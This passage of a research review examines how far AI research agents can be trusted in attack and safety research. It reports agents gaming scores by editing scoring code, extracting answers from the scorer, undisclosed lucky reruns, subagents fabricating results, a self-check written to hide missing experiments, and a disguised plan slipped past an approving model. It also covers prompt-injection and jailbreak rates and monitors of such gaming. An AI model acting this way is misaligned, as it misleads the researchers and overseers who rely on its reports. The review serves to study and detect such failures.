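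Both agents also barely acknowledged existing work in their write-ups, even when their reasoning showed that they had built on it. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO but did not mention it in its write-up. In attack research, the same omission could make a published jailbreak look new.

### Agents that gave up attractive claims

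Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found the opposite tendency. They gave agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers and had those papers' authors grade the results. One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data has become less accurate.

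Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. It could delegate work to subagents and had several AI reviewers to criticize its drafts.

The team reviewed the logs and code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments. In a survey before the experiments, seven of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to cherry-pick results or try different analyses until one looked good, and four had expected an agent to misreport whether an experiment had succeeded.

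The agents started with marketable claims and withdrew them when the evidence contradicted them. The agent studying personality traits had planned to show that trained traits carry over to other behaviors, but it gave up that claim after an early test found no effect. It later gave a rival method the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The other agent rejected each of its early ideas and wrote a paper about a negative result.

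The subagents were less reliable. The researchers found five cases in which a subagent made up or misrepresented results. They had told the main agent to check the subagents' work, and it caught all five cases before they reached the final papers. Without that instruction, some of the false results might have stayed in.

The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the paper on tabular data got a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, wrote that its results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices" and that the agent appeared to have picked the main traits by hand. Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had tested a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

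An agent can disclose its experiments and still reach a conclusion that depends on a narrow choice of tests. The team's definition of reward hacking covered only papers that misled a reviewer into rewarding an attractive but unsupported result. Some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking. Settling early would be a problem in attack research, because giving up after a few weak attacks can make a defense look robust.

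### Why the studies differ

The choice of model cannot fully explain the difference. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. In InnovationEval, the same model reran its experiments to get a better score and did not disclose the reruns.

The agents' goals are a more likely explanation. The goal in InnovationEval was to beat a baseline, and lucky reruns help with that. In the other study, the goal was to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. One lucky number would not have been enough for that, but agents could still write up a negative result. They had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them toward negative ones.

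Kirgis and colleagues also told their agents about the evaluation, which could have made the agents more careful. A quick experiment by the forum user peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives some reason to doubt that it did. It gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.1 took shortcuts in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it, while Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. Neither study used a model as recent as Fable 5.2, so knowing they were being tested probably made little difference to the agents, but it could distort the results if researchers repeat the studies with newer models.

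Chance could also explain some of the difference, since Kirgis and colleagues' main results come from only two runs, plus the one repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol. A better test would be to run the same model and scaffold on one question many times, asking it to get the highest score in half the runs and to report whatever it finds in the other half. Researchers could then compare each report with the logs.

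## Do the numbers in agents' reports match their experiments?

Most numbers in agents' reports match their experiments, but few agent-written papers pass a full audit. In an October 2026 benchmark, nine agents wrote 135 research papers, and only 21 passed a check of whether the paper matched the work behind it. Another team then labeled numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Most of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files, but as the result of a different experiment or measurement. The papers were in the physical and computational sciences, so applying these findings to attacks on safety defenses is an inference.

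### Three ways a reported number can be wrong

An agent can report a number that no experiment produced. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which proposes a way to audit agent-written papers, lists several versions of this fault, such as results typed straight into the code.

An agent can also report a real number from the wrong run or metric. For example, after testing a model with and without a filter, the agent might give the unfiltered model's rate as the filtered model's.

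Finally, an agent can misdescribe a number that is correct and comes from the right run. This is easy to do with attack success rates. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success on each try, and the agent tries it ten times on every prompt. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. If the agent reports 65% as the success rate per try, the attack looks more than six times as strong as it is.

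Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives both kinds of rate for the same attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, gave its automated prompt injection attacker 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without added protection against prompt injection, the results were:

| Model | Successful tries | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 (78%) |
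| Opus 5, with reasoning on | 2.68% | 27 of 40 (68%) |

Opus 5 did better on both measures. But a report that compared Fable 5.1's 9.26% on one measure with Opus 5's 68% on the other, and called both "attack success rate", would reverse the ranking.

A reader cannot calculate one rate from the other, because the successes were concentrated in some of the scenarios. If every try had a 9.26% chance of success, 200 tries at each of the 40 scenarios would almost certainly have beaten them all, but nine were never beaten.

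The 9.26% figure is accurate for the system as users encounter it, but it is also easy to misreport as a result for Fable 5.1 alone. A safety classifier redirected most of the requests, and the older Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded.

Human researchers make such mistakes too. Gray Swan found that it had mislabeled some earlier results for Claude models as "without thinking" when the models had reasoned before answering. A default setting had changed, and the test code had not set it explicitly. In the corrected results for attacks on agents that operate a computer, 0.18% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with reasoning and 3.57% without it, so a wrong label could put the reported rate off by a factor of about 20.

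Readers often lack the information to notice when a report misdescribes a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed jailbreak studies and found that definitions of the attack success rate were often ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation. They add that later researchers often cannot correct the problem unless the original team logged its data in great detail.

### What the benchmark asked and how it graded

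To build the benchmark in *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories. The scientists proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated what each would have to show to succeed. This produced 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics.

Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions. It had internet access and no time limit, and it had to submit a paper with the code and logs behind it. GPT-6 Astra, acting as auditor, graded each submission four times against a rubric with three stages:

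1. **Integrity.** Does the paper match the work, with every number traceable to a log?
2. **Completeness.** Did the agent provide all the required files and records?
3. **Sufficiency.** Does the result meet the conditions the scientist set?

A paper passed a stage only if it met all of that stage's criteria. Of the 135 papers, 21 passed the integrity stage, one of those was also complete, and none met the scientists' conditions.

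A paper failed the integrity stage if it missed any of its roughly 18 criteria. The papers met about 80% of the individual criteria, so the low pass rate does not mean that most of their content was false. If Lee and colleagues had let papers miss up to a tenth of the criteria, 31 would have passed instead of 21.

GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed.

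The auditor found 90 papers whose text did not match the code, 85 whose reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 in which the agent claimed to have finished work it had not done. Only two papers presented hard-coded values as computed results. These counts overlap because a paper could fail in several ways.

In one run, Fable 5 misled itself about whether its experiments were complete. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but its code scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished, and gave that program the same incomplete schedule. The program therefore reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments were missing. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found some kind of overly lenient self-checking in 58.

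The researchers also compared the auditor's grades with the opinions of the scientists, who read some of the papers without knowing which agent had written them. The auditor agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a paper had achieved its goal. But the researchers didn't ask the scientists to trace numbers to the logs, so this agreement is little evidence that the integrity grades are correct.

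### Invented or misplaced?

To find out what the failures consisted of, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, went through all 540 audits criterion by criterion.

| What the criterion required | Share failed |
|---|---|
| The paper describes the code accurately | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| Claims about what the agent ran are true | 26% |
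| The paper treats the baseline honestly | 8% |
| No selective reporting | 5% |
| No hard-coded values | 1% |

Most failures were mismatches between what the paper reported and what the agent did, and signs of overt cheating were rare. Typically, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten repeats when the agent had run nine. The 5% figure for selective reporting may be too low, because an agent that reruns an experiment to get a lucky score, as two did in InnovationEval, still reports a real result.

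Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers, comparing each with the agent's result files. Of these, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors. The other 211 were results:

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the result the paper describes | 158 |
| Found in the files only for something else | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) existed in the files but belonged elsewhere. The share falls to 81% after weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers. The weighting was necessary because the researchers had deliberately included many numbers that their automatic checker had approved.

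Some of the misattributed numbers look like ordinary mix-ups. One paper reported the baseline method's accuracy as the new method's, and another reported a standard deviation from a different experiment as an error rate. Others reported one run's result as an average over several runs.

A matching value in the files does not prove that the agent copied it from there. One paper reported that a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57. The only match was a log entry for a step that took 1.57 seconds, which is almost certainly a coincidence.

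Such coincidences are common because an agent's files can contain thousands of numbers. When the researchers changed reported values slightly to make them false, 88% of the false values still matched a number in the files. An invented number could therefore easily be among the 47, so four in five is better read as an upper estimate of misattribution. The six missing numbers were not necessarily invented, since an agent may have computed them without saving them or taken them from earlier publications.

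### How the claim checker works

Checking whether a reported number appears in the files cannot catch misattribution, because a misattributed number is in the files by definition. In the labeled samples, 87–95% of the unsupported numbers appeared somewhere in the files and so passed this check.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that checks whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It uses fixed rules instead of a language model:

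1. It extracts the numbers from the paper, along with the words around each one or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption. It skips whole numbers and those with only one significant digit, which match too many other things.
2. It collects every number in the agent's machine-written result files, along with its label. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, since a number there is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
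3. It finds the entries that round to the reported number, leaving out large blocks of raw data.
4. It scores how well the words in each entry's label match the words around the reported number. The best score must be at least 0.12.
5. It repeats the scoring with up to ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The real number must score higher than every decoy.

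If the number passes both tests, the checker certifies it. The score is

score = shared words / (√(different words in both texts combined) × √(words around the number)).

For example, if the text around the number has nine different words, the label has four, and three words appear in both, the two texts have ten different words in total. The score is 3 / (√10 × √9) ≈ 0.32, which is above the threshold.

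Two numbers from the labeled papers show the difference this makes. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits for half of a particle chain. Its files contained 0.87487 under a label with the words "half chain entropy bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the checker certified the number. Another paper reported 0.1000 as the result of a method for encoding sensor data. That value appeared 24 times in the files, so a simple search would have accepted it. But the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, and the checker did not certify the number. The human labelers agreed with the checker on both numbers.

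### What the checker caught and missed

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labeled results, and 78 of those (92%) were correct, meaning the labelers had traced them to the right source. The researchers set the rules before labeling any results, so they could not have adjusted the rules to fit the labels.

The word-matching score did the most to raise the share of accepted numbers that were traceable, which was only 77% without it. The decoy test did not change that share further, but with it the checker certified only 1.3% of deliberately false values, down from 18.9%. The test would matter most for an agent that invented numbers.

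However, the checker leaves most numbers undecided, certifying only 23% of the results after weighting. Most of the uncertified results were also traceable, including 57% of those in papers the researchers had set aside for the final test. A reader who assumed that an uncertified number was false would usually be wrong.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 5.5 do the labelers' job, giving it the labeling instructions, the text around each number and the three best matches from the files. The table compares the methods on the 129 results the researchers had not used for tuning.

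| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 94) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 94 | 33 |
| Opus 5.5 | 91 | 11 |
| Claim checker | 51 | 6 |
| Checker and Opus 5.5 both accept | 51 | 1 |

Opus 5.5 recognized nearly all the supported numbers, but across all 211 results it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. All 19 appeared in the files, but as values for something else. When Opus 5.5 and the checker both accepted a number, they were almost always right, so the methods work best together. Opus 5.5 relied on the checker's search to find the three candidate matches, so its results do not show how well it would do alone.

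Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 99 of the 135 papers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's and 8–17% in the other seven agents' papers. They attribute the gap to how traceable the agents' numbers are, because in the labeled papers the checker had found about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents. That comparison is weak because they had sampled numbers from each labeled paper so that about 40% were certified, which makes the two shares more similar.

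The checker must work better on some agents' files than on others. After weighting, it found only about a third of traceable numbers overall, and at that rate it could not have certified 76% of Astra's numbers. Some of the gap between agents probably comes from clearer labels in the result files. Clear labels are useful because they make a report easier to check, but the gap does not mean that the other agents' numbers are wrong.

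The auditor rated Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly for integrity as Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of their numbers. The auditor had only two or three criteria per paper about tracing numbers, so it may have checked a few main results and missed problems elsewhere. The numbers may also have been correct but hard for the checker to match. A manual check of 14 uncertified numbers found that some were traceable, while the agent had apparently computed others during writing and never saved them.

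### When two auditors disagree

The benchmark's pass rate depends on which model does the auditing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 audit 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria as GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them on integrity, while Astra passed six. Their verdicts differed on eight papers, seven of which Opus 5.5 passed.

Some of the disagreement could be chance. In a separate test by Lee and colleagues, each model audited the same 52 papers four times. Astra reached the same integrity verdict every time for 87% of the papers, and Opus 5.5 for only 69%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 grade most of their 30 papers just once. But Opus 5.5 was also more lenient on the individual integrity criteria, failing papers 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and chance is unlikely to explain that difference (p = 0.014).

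No human reviewed the criteria on which the two auditors disagreed, so it is unknown whether the more lenient or the stricter one was right more often.

Each auditor might also favor models from its own company. Opus 5.5 reduced the failure rate most in percentage points for Anthropic's agents, from 16.7% to 8.1%, but the differences between companies could be due to chance. The rate for OpenAI's agents started lower and fell proportionally more, from 3.5% to 1.3%. Both auditors rated OpenAI's agents as the most reliable, so favoritism alone doesn't explain Astra's high grades for its own papers.

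### What carries over to attack research

Misattribution is probably at least as easy in attack research. A typical study tests several attacks against several defenses on several models, so its files contain many results whose labels differ by only a word or two. If an agent confuses "defended" with "undefended", it can report an attack success rate of 80% as 5%, or the reverse.

Searching for a value would be even less informative than it was in the benchmark. A test on 40 prompts has only 41 possible success rates, so several attacks are likely to have the same rate. Small tests would also make the checker's decoys less useful. The decoys for a rate of 12.5% include 12.3% and 12.7%, which are impossible with 40 prompts. They would rarely match anything, so the real number would automatically match better than they do. Catching a misattributed rate would then depend almost entirely on the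 labels.

The error rates may not apply in other settings. Nguyen and Bagci (2026) found in *PaperAnchor* that almost all the numbers agents added were correct when they revised papers using results that other researchers had already produced. The agents in *Into the Unknown* also had to plan and run the experiments, which gave them more chances to lose track of what they had done. The large differences between those agents suggest that it is better to check each agent's record than to assume one error rate for all.

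A number that can be traced to the logs can still mislead. If the filter in an experiment never ran, the logs still contain an attack success rate under the right name. The checker would also miss most misdescribed rates. For example, an agent's code might count a prompt as a success if any of ten tries works, and save the result as "attack success rate". If the report described this number as the attack success rate per try, the description would match the label closely enough to pass the checker. To catch the error, an auditor would have to read the counting code or recalculate the rate from a record of every try.

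## Do agents cheat when told to raise a score?

Agents often game a score when they can access the code or data behind it, and telling them not to only sometimes helps. But many of their gains are real. In two Anthropic studies, methods that agents developed to raise a score also worked on data the agents had never seen, although one method produced no clear gain at production scale.

### Honest errors and gaming

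An agent may report that its attack beat a filter that never ran. This is an honest error if a bug disabled the filter, but it is gaming if the agent disabled the filter to raise its attack success rate. The reported number could be the same in both cases, but bugs can raise or lower a score, while gaming raises it. An agent that keeps whatever raises its score will tend to collect more such tricks the longer it runs.

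It is hard to tell whether an agent intended to mislead, and its results can be misleading even if it didn't. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that research agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without trying to sabotage the work.

Attack research is prone to gaming because success is usually a single number and the agent often controls the code that computes it. Searching for loopholes is also the agent's job. A jailbreak exploits a response the safeguard's designers did not intend, and AlphaEvolve's server-crashing prompts exploited the scoring program similarly. An agent told never to exploit loopholes could not do the work, so researchers have to specify which system it may attack and which it must leave alone. In Claudini, one run produced both better attack algorithms and ways around the scoring rules.

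*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides gaming into two overlapping kinds that need different fixes. In the first, the score rewards the wrong thing, as it did with AlphaEvolve, and researchers have to change the score. In the second, the score is reasonable but the agent can bypass the task, for example by editing the scoring code, and researchers have to block the bypass.

### How often agents take a shortcut

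*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents tamper with scoring code. The agents had to improve a machine learning model on one of three tasks, such as predicting credit risk, and could edit any file, including the scoring program. The researchers logged the agents' edits and the data files that the training code opened. They also compared the reported score with one from a clean copy of the scoring program. The agents changed the scoring program in half the episodes, but their training code never opened the held-out data.

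The 50% figure is weak evidence about current agents because it comes from two small, old models, and any edit to the scoring program counted as an attempt. It also combines equal numbers of runs from two versions of the agent, so one version may have edited the program every time and the other never. But many reported scores were well above the true ones, so the edits were not all harmless.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents coding tasks that they could pass only by breaking the instructions. The researchers altered the tests to contradict the written description, for example by requiring a prime-checking function to reject 7, and told the agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone. With one altered test per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from large software projects and 2.9% of the short programming puzzles. Some agents edited the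 tests. Others wrote code that recognized the test inputs, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

These rates come from tasks where honest work can't succeed, so they probably overstate how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. But honest work may also fail against a strong defense, leaving the agent with an attack success rate of zero to report.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents tasks with an optional shortcut. The agents built models to predict values in synthetic tables, and each task had a flaw that could raise the public score without helping on hidden data. Two judge models classified 57.1% of the runs as gaming. In one task, the test examples had near-copies in the training data, so an agent could look up the answers. The rate was 72.5% on that task but 16.3% on one where the labels were random and the honest result was 50% accuracy.

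Some of those runs may have been honest errors, because the judges counted a solution as gaming if it did much worse on hidden data, even if ordinary optimization had produced it. In a further check, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of their gamed runs. But an agent can notice a shortcut without recognizing that it is wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its gamed runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7%.

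The three studies count different acts under different conditions, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, warns against pooling such rates. Together, the three studies show that gaming is common when agents have an easy opportunity, but they do not establish how often it happens in attack research.

### Loopholes that the designers did not foresee

The researchers in those studies knew in advance which kinds of gaming to look for, but ordinary benchmarks have flaws that their designers missed. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes BenchJack, which searches for such flaws automatically. Simple exploits gave it near-perfect scores on nine of ten agent benchmarks, mostly through design flaws that affected almost every task. This shows what agents could exploit. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out that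 researchers have to read the records of agents' runs to find out which flaws agents actually exploit.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, provides one such record. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work. Two of the researchers had earlier reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four existing methods.

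The researchers had tried to make the tasks hard to game, but the agents found four ways that none of them had predicted:

- **Patterns in the data.** On math problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding problems, they grouped the solutions by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often right.
- **Lucky runs.** They trained with many random starting values, kept the best-scoring model and used it to train the next one.
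- **Answers leaked by the scorer.** They changed the answer to one test question and checked whether the total score rose, which revealed the correct answer.
- **Running the code.** They wrote tests for the coding solutions to find out which ones worked, so they needed neither the weak teacher nor the strong student.

When the researchers blocked one way of cheating, the agents found others. Capping the number of submissions helped only when the cap was extreme, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under looser caps, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

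A quick check at the start or end of a run can miss gaming. In the 314 gamed runs that *BenchShield* (2026) describes, the agents usually did legitimate work first and took the shortcut partway through.

### Whether the gains survive on fresh data

The 0.97 score needed a further test because the agents could check their answers against the scorer as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two methods that the agents had developed on chat data on math and coding data, allowing new settings but no other changes. The best method worked on both datasets, and the other worked only on math. They also applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. The result improved by 0.5 points, which could be noise, though they suspect their implementation was partly to blame for the small gain.

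As with GPT-5.5's trick in Claudini, testing on fresh data did not catch every shortcut. On the original math and coding tasks, some methods that gamed the score also passed tests on harder problems, because the patterns they exploited appeared there too.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published in August, tested gains more thoroughly. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models to avoid ten alignment failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For jailbreaks and prompt injection, this meant building defenses instead of attacking them.

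Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They tried to raise a model's scores on three to five benchmarks, each measured as the share of the possible improvement achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

If a model's score rises from 60% to 90%, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method got zero if the model's score on even one benchmark did not improve. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

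The researchers then ran three kinds of tests that the agents had not optimized for:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A benchmark the agents never saw | The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten failures |
| Petri, an automated auditor that invents scenarios and questions the model for up to five turns | The selected method beat the untrained model in almost every comparison |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | The gains held |

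This is good evidence that the agents had changed the models' behavior and not just their benchmark scores. However, the tests could miss side effects. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but their check could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

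The comparison with people is weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing methods, and received 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method won on all seven. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

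The agents' advantage over humans also depends on which human score is used. On deception, Anthropic compares the 85% of the gap that the agents closed with the 20% that six human researchers closed on average. But the agents' method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

A monitor that read all 1,601 runs afterward found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of those 39, the agent reran the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance, as two agents did in InnovationEval. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the model that had to approve it. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from these attempts.

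The true rate may be higher, because monitors miss some gaming. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested how well models find gaming in 169 records of research runs, most of which had gaming added artificially. The typical record had 264 commands, one of which was part of the gaming. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the gaming commands on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were part of the gaming. Chen and colleagues used a different monitoring method, so these error rates do not apply directly to their study.

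### Instructions, training or restricted access?

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce gaming, with very different results.

| Measure | Tested on | Gaming without it | Gaming with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against shortcuts (Prasad and colleagues) | Average of seven agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |
| Instruction to stop and report bad tests (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5, short puzzles | 92% | 1% |
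| Similar instruction (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5, large projects | 66% | 54% |
| Option to hand the task to a person (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5, large projects | 54% | 9% |
| Scoring from a protected copy of the code (Atinafu and Cohen) | Two small models | 50% | 0% |

The instructions that worked best gave the agent an acceptable way to fail. All the prompts that Zhong and colleagues compared on the puzzles forbade changing the tests, so that rule cannot explain why cheating fell from 92% to 1%. The strictest prompt also told the agent to stop and explain when a test was wrong. A similar prompt helped much less on large projects, but adding an option to hand the task to a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate to 9%. That option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating far less.

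Evidence is mixed on whether telling agents not to cheat prevents it. Li and colleagues found in early experiments that agents rarely gamed the score when the instructions forbade it. In a small trial by Prasad and colleagues, agents cheated in none of four runs with an existing benchmark's prompt, and in four of five runs after the researchers removed four rules from it. But in their main study, a rule against shortcuts lowered the cheating rate by only about six percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gamed the score more often with the rule than without it. Asking agents to assess each experiment's validity did not help either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026*, a review by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, notes that agents sometimes mention such a rule in their reasoning and break it anyway.

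Training can make gaming worse. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), DeepSeek-V3 gamed the score in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%, though this is only one pair of models. Training can also reduce gaming. Reward hacking was one of the ten failures that agents reduced in the August study, but that result is for a small model tested on questions and simulated conversations. It does not show that the training would stop a capable agent from gaming a long research project.

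Restricting access has the strongest support, although the drop to zero in the table follows from the design. An agent can still edit its own copy of the scoring program, but the edit no longer affects the score. Closing one route leaves the others open. Atinafu and Cohen's scripted attacker always succeeded when they protected only the scoring code or only the held-out data, and always failed when they protected both. The scorer's feedback is another route, which agents used to extract labels in the weak-to-strong study. In the August study, agents submitted a trained model instead of individual answers, so they could not extract labels this way.

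Protections against cheating have drawbacks. Scoring from a protected copy made the agents' runs 25–31% longer in Atinafu and Cohen's study, and hiding the tests made agents worse at solvable tasks in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. Researchers also cannot completely isolate an agent doing attack research, because it needs to query its target and sometimes inspect the target's internals. But it does not need to edit the judge or see the held-out requests, and researchers can let it report that no attack worked.

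## What does it show when an agent fails to break a defense?

An agent's failure to break a defense is weak evidence that the defense is robust, unless the agent usually succeeds against similar defenses that can be broken. Testers can measure how often it succeeds by including positive controls, which are defenses they already know can be broken, alongside the real target. Even a strong agent's failure is evidence of robustness only against the kinds of attack it tried.

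### Six reasons an attack can fail

An agent may find no successful attack for several reasons:

- The defense is strong.
- The agent lacks the skill to find the weakness.
- The budget was too small.
- The tools were broken. For example, the judge missed harmful replies, or the code counted errors as blocked attacks.
- The agent refused the task, or safeguards on the attacking model blocked it.
- The agent did not try hard. It may have tried a few old attacks and stopped, or spent its time gaming the score.

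Only the first reason is about the defense. In Anthropic's cyberattack tests, most of the failures of the company's earlier automated system had other causes, since Anvil, with a similar budget, succeeded on at least 43 of the 49 tasks that system had failed. Human failures were no more reliable as evidence of a strong defense. 智东西 reports that outside experts also failed on tasks from two other sets, and that Anvil broke all of those tasks.

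An agent can also miss weaknesses by making too few attempts. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for prompt injections against a Claude model that operates a computer through its graphical interface. Without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, but the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th. One attempt per case would therefore have missed more than three-quarters of the weaknesses that 200 attempts exposed. With safeguards, the attacker still succeeded in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt.

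An agent's effort is hard to judge from its written report, but the logs can help. More than 84% of Anvil's sessions included at least five attempts in a row to find the limit of what the classifier would allow. A log with only three attempts before a claim of robustness would suggest too little effort. A model can also underperform on purpose without anyone noticing, and *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) notes that some models have shown signs of this.

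A null result also goes out of date because attackers improve as models do. Anvil, for example, improved with stronger versions of Claude. A defense that held against last year's agent therefore needs to be tested again.

### How much a failure should change the estimate

Suppose 80 of 100 defenses are breakable within a given threat model and budget. An agent that breaks 37% of the breakable ones will break about 30 and fail on the other 50. It will also fail on the 20 that nobody could break, so about 50 of its 70 failures will be against breakable defenses. A failure therefore lowers the chance that a defense is breakable only from 80% to about 72%.

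An agent that breaks 95% of the breakable defenses will fail on only four of them, plus the same 20. A failure by this agent lowers the chance to 4 in 24, or about 17%. In general,

P(breakable | failure) = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)],

where b is the chance beforehand that the defense is breakable and d is the agent's chance of breaking a defense that is. The formula assumes that someone has checked the agent's successes, so that it never "breaks" an unbreakable defense.

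The 37% is only an illustration. It is the share of all the real defenses in AutoAdvExBench that the best ensemble broke. The figure dates from 2025, and today's agents would probably do better. Some of those defenses may also not have been breakable under the benchmark's rule. If 80% were breakable, the ensemble broke about 46% of those, and its failure to break a defense would lower the chance that the defense is breakable from 80% to 68%.

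The starting estimate of the chance that a defense can be broken matters as much as the agent. For deployed models' safeguards, it should probably be well above 80%, because UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested. If the starting estimate is 95%, even a failure by the stronger agent leaves a 49% chance that the safeguards are breakable. UK AISI also developed what it believes is the first automated attack to beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Earlier automated attacks on those classifiers had failed because of the attacks' own limits.

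Running the same agent again adds less evidence than it seems to, because agents often fail for the same reason each time. If the 37% agent's two runs were independent, two failures would lower the chance from 80% to 61%, but a shared cause of failure makes the drop smaller. No agent in AutoAdvExBench broke any of the sixteen defenses written in an old version of TensorFlow, so a second failure on one of those would have added almost no evidence. A different agent or a different kind of attack is usually a better use of the budget.

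### What zero successes can rule out

When every attempt fails, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 attempts without a success, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. This bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, a shortcut that works well above about 30 attempts.

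The application-code filter let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, so its limit is 0.02% per attack. At that rate, an attacker who also made 15,000 tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The limit is more reassuring when attackers get only a few tries, for example because the company bans their accounts.

The rule also assumes that the tries are independent. In attack research they rarely are, because some scenarios are much harder to break than others, as in Gray Swan's coding tests. Suppose an agent makes 200 tries at each of ten scenarios and always fails. Treating all 2,000 tries as independent gives a limit of 0.15%. But if the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, the agent has effectively run only ten independent tests, and up to 26% of similar scenarios could be breakable.

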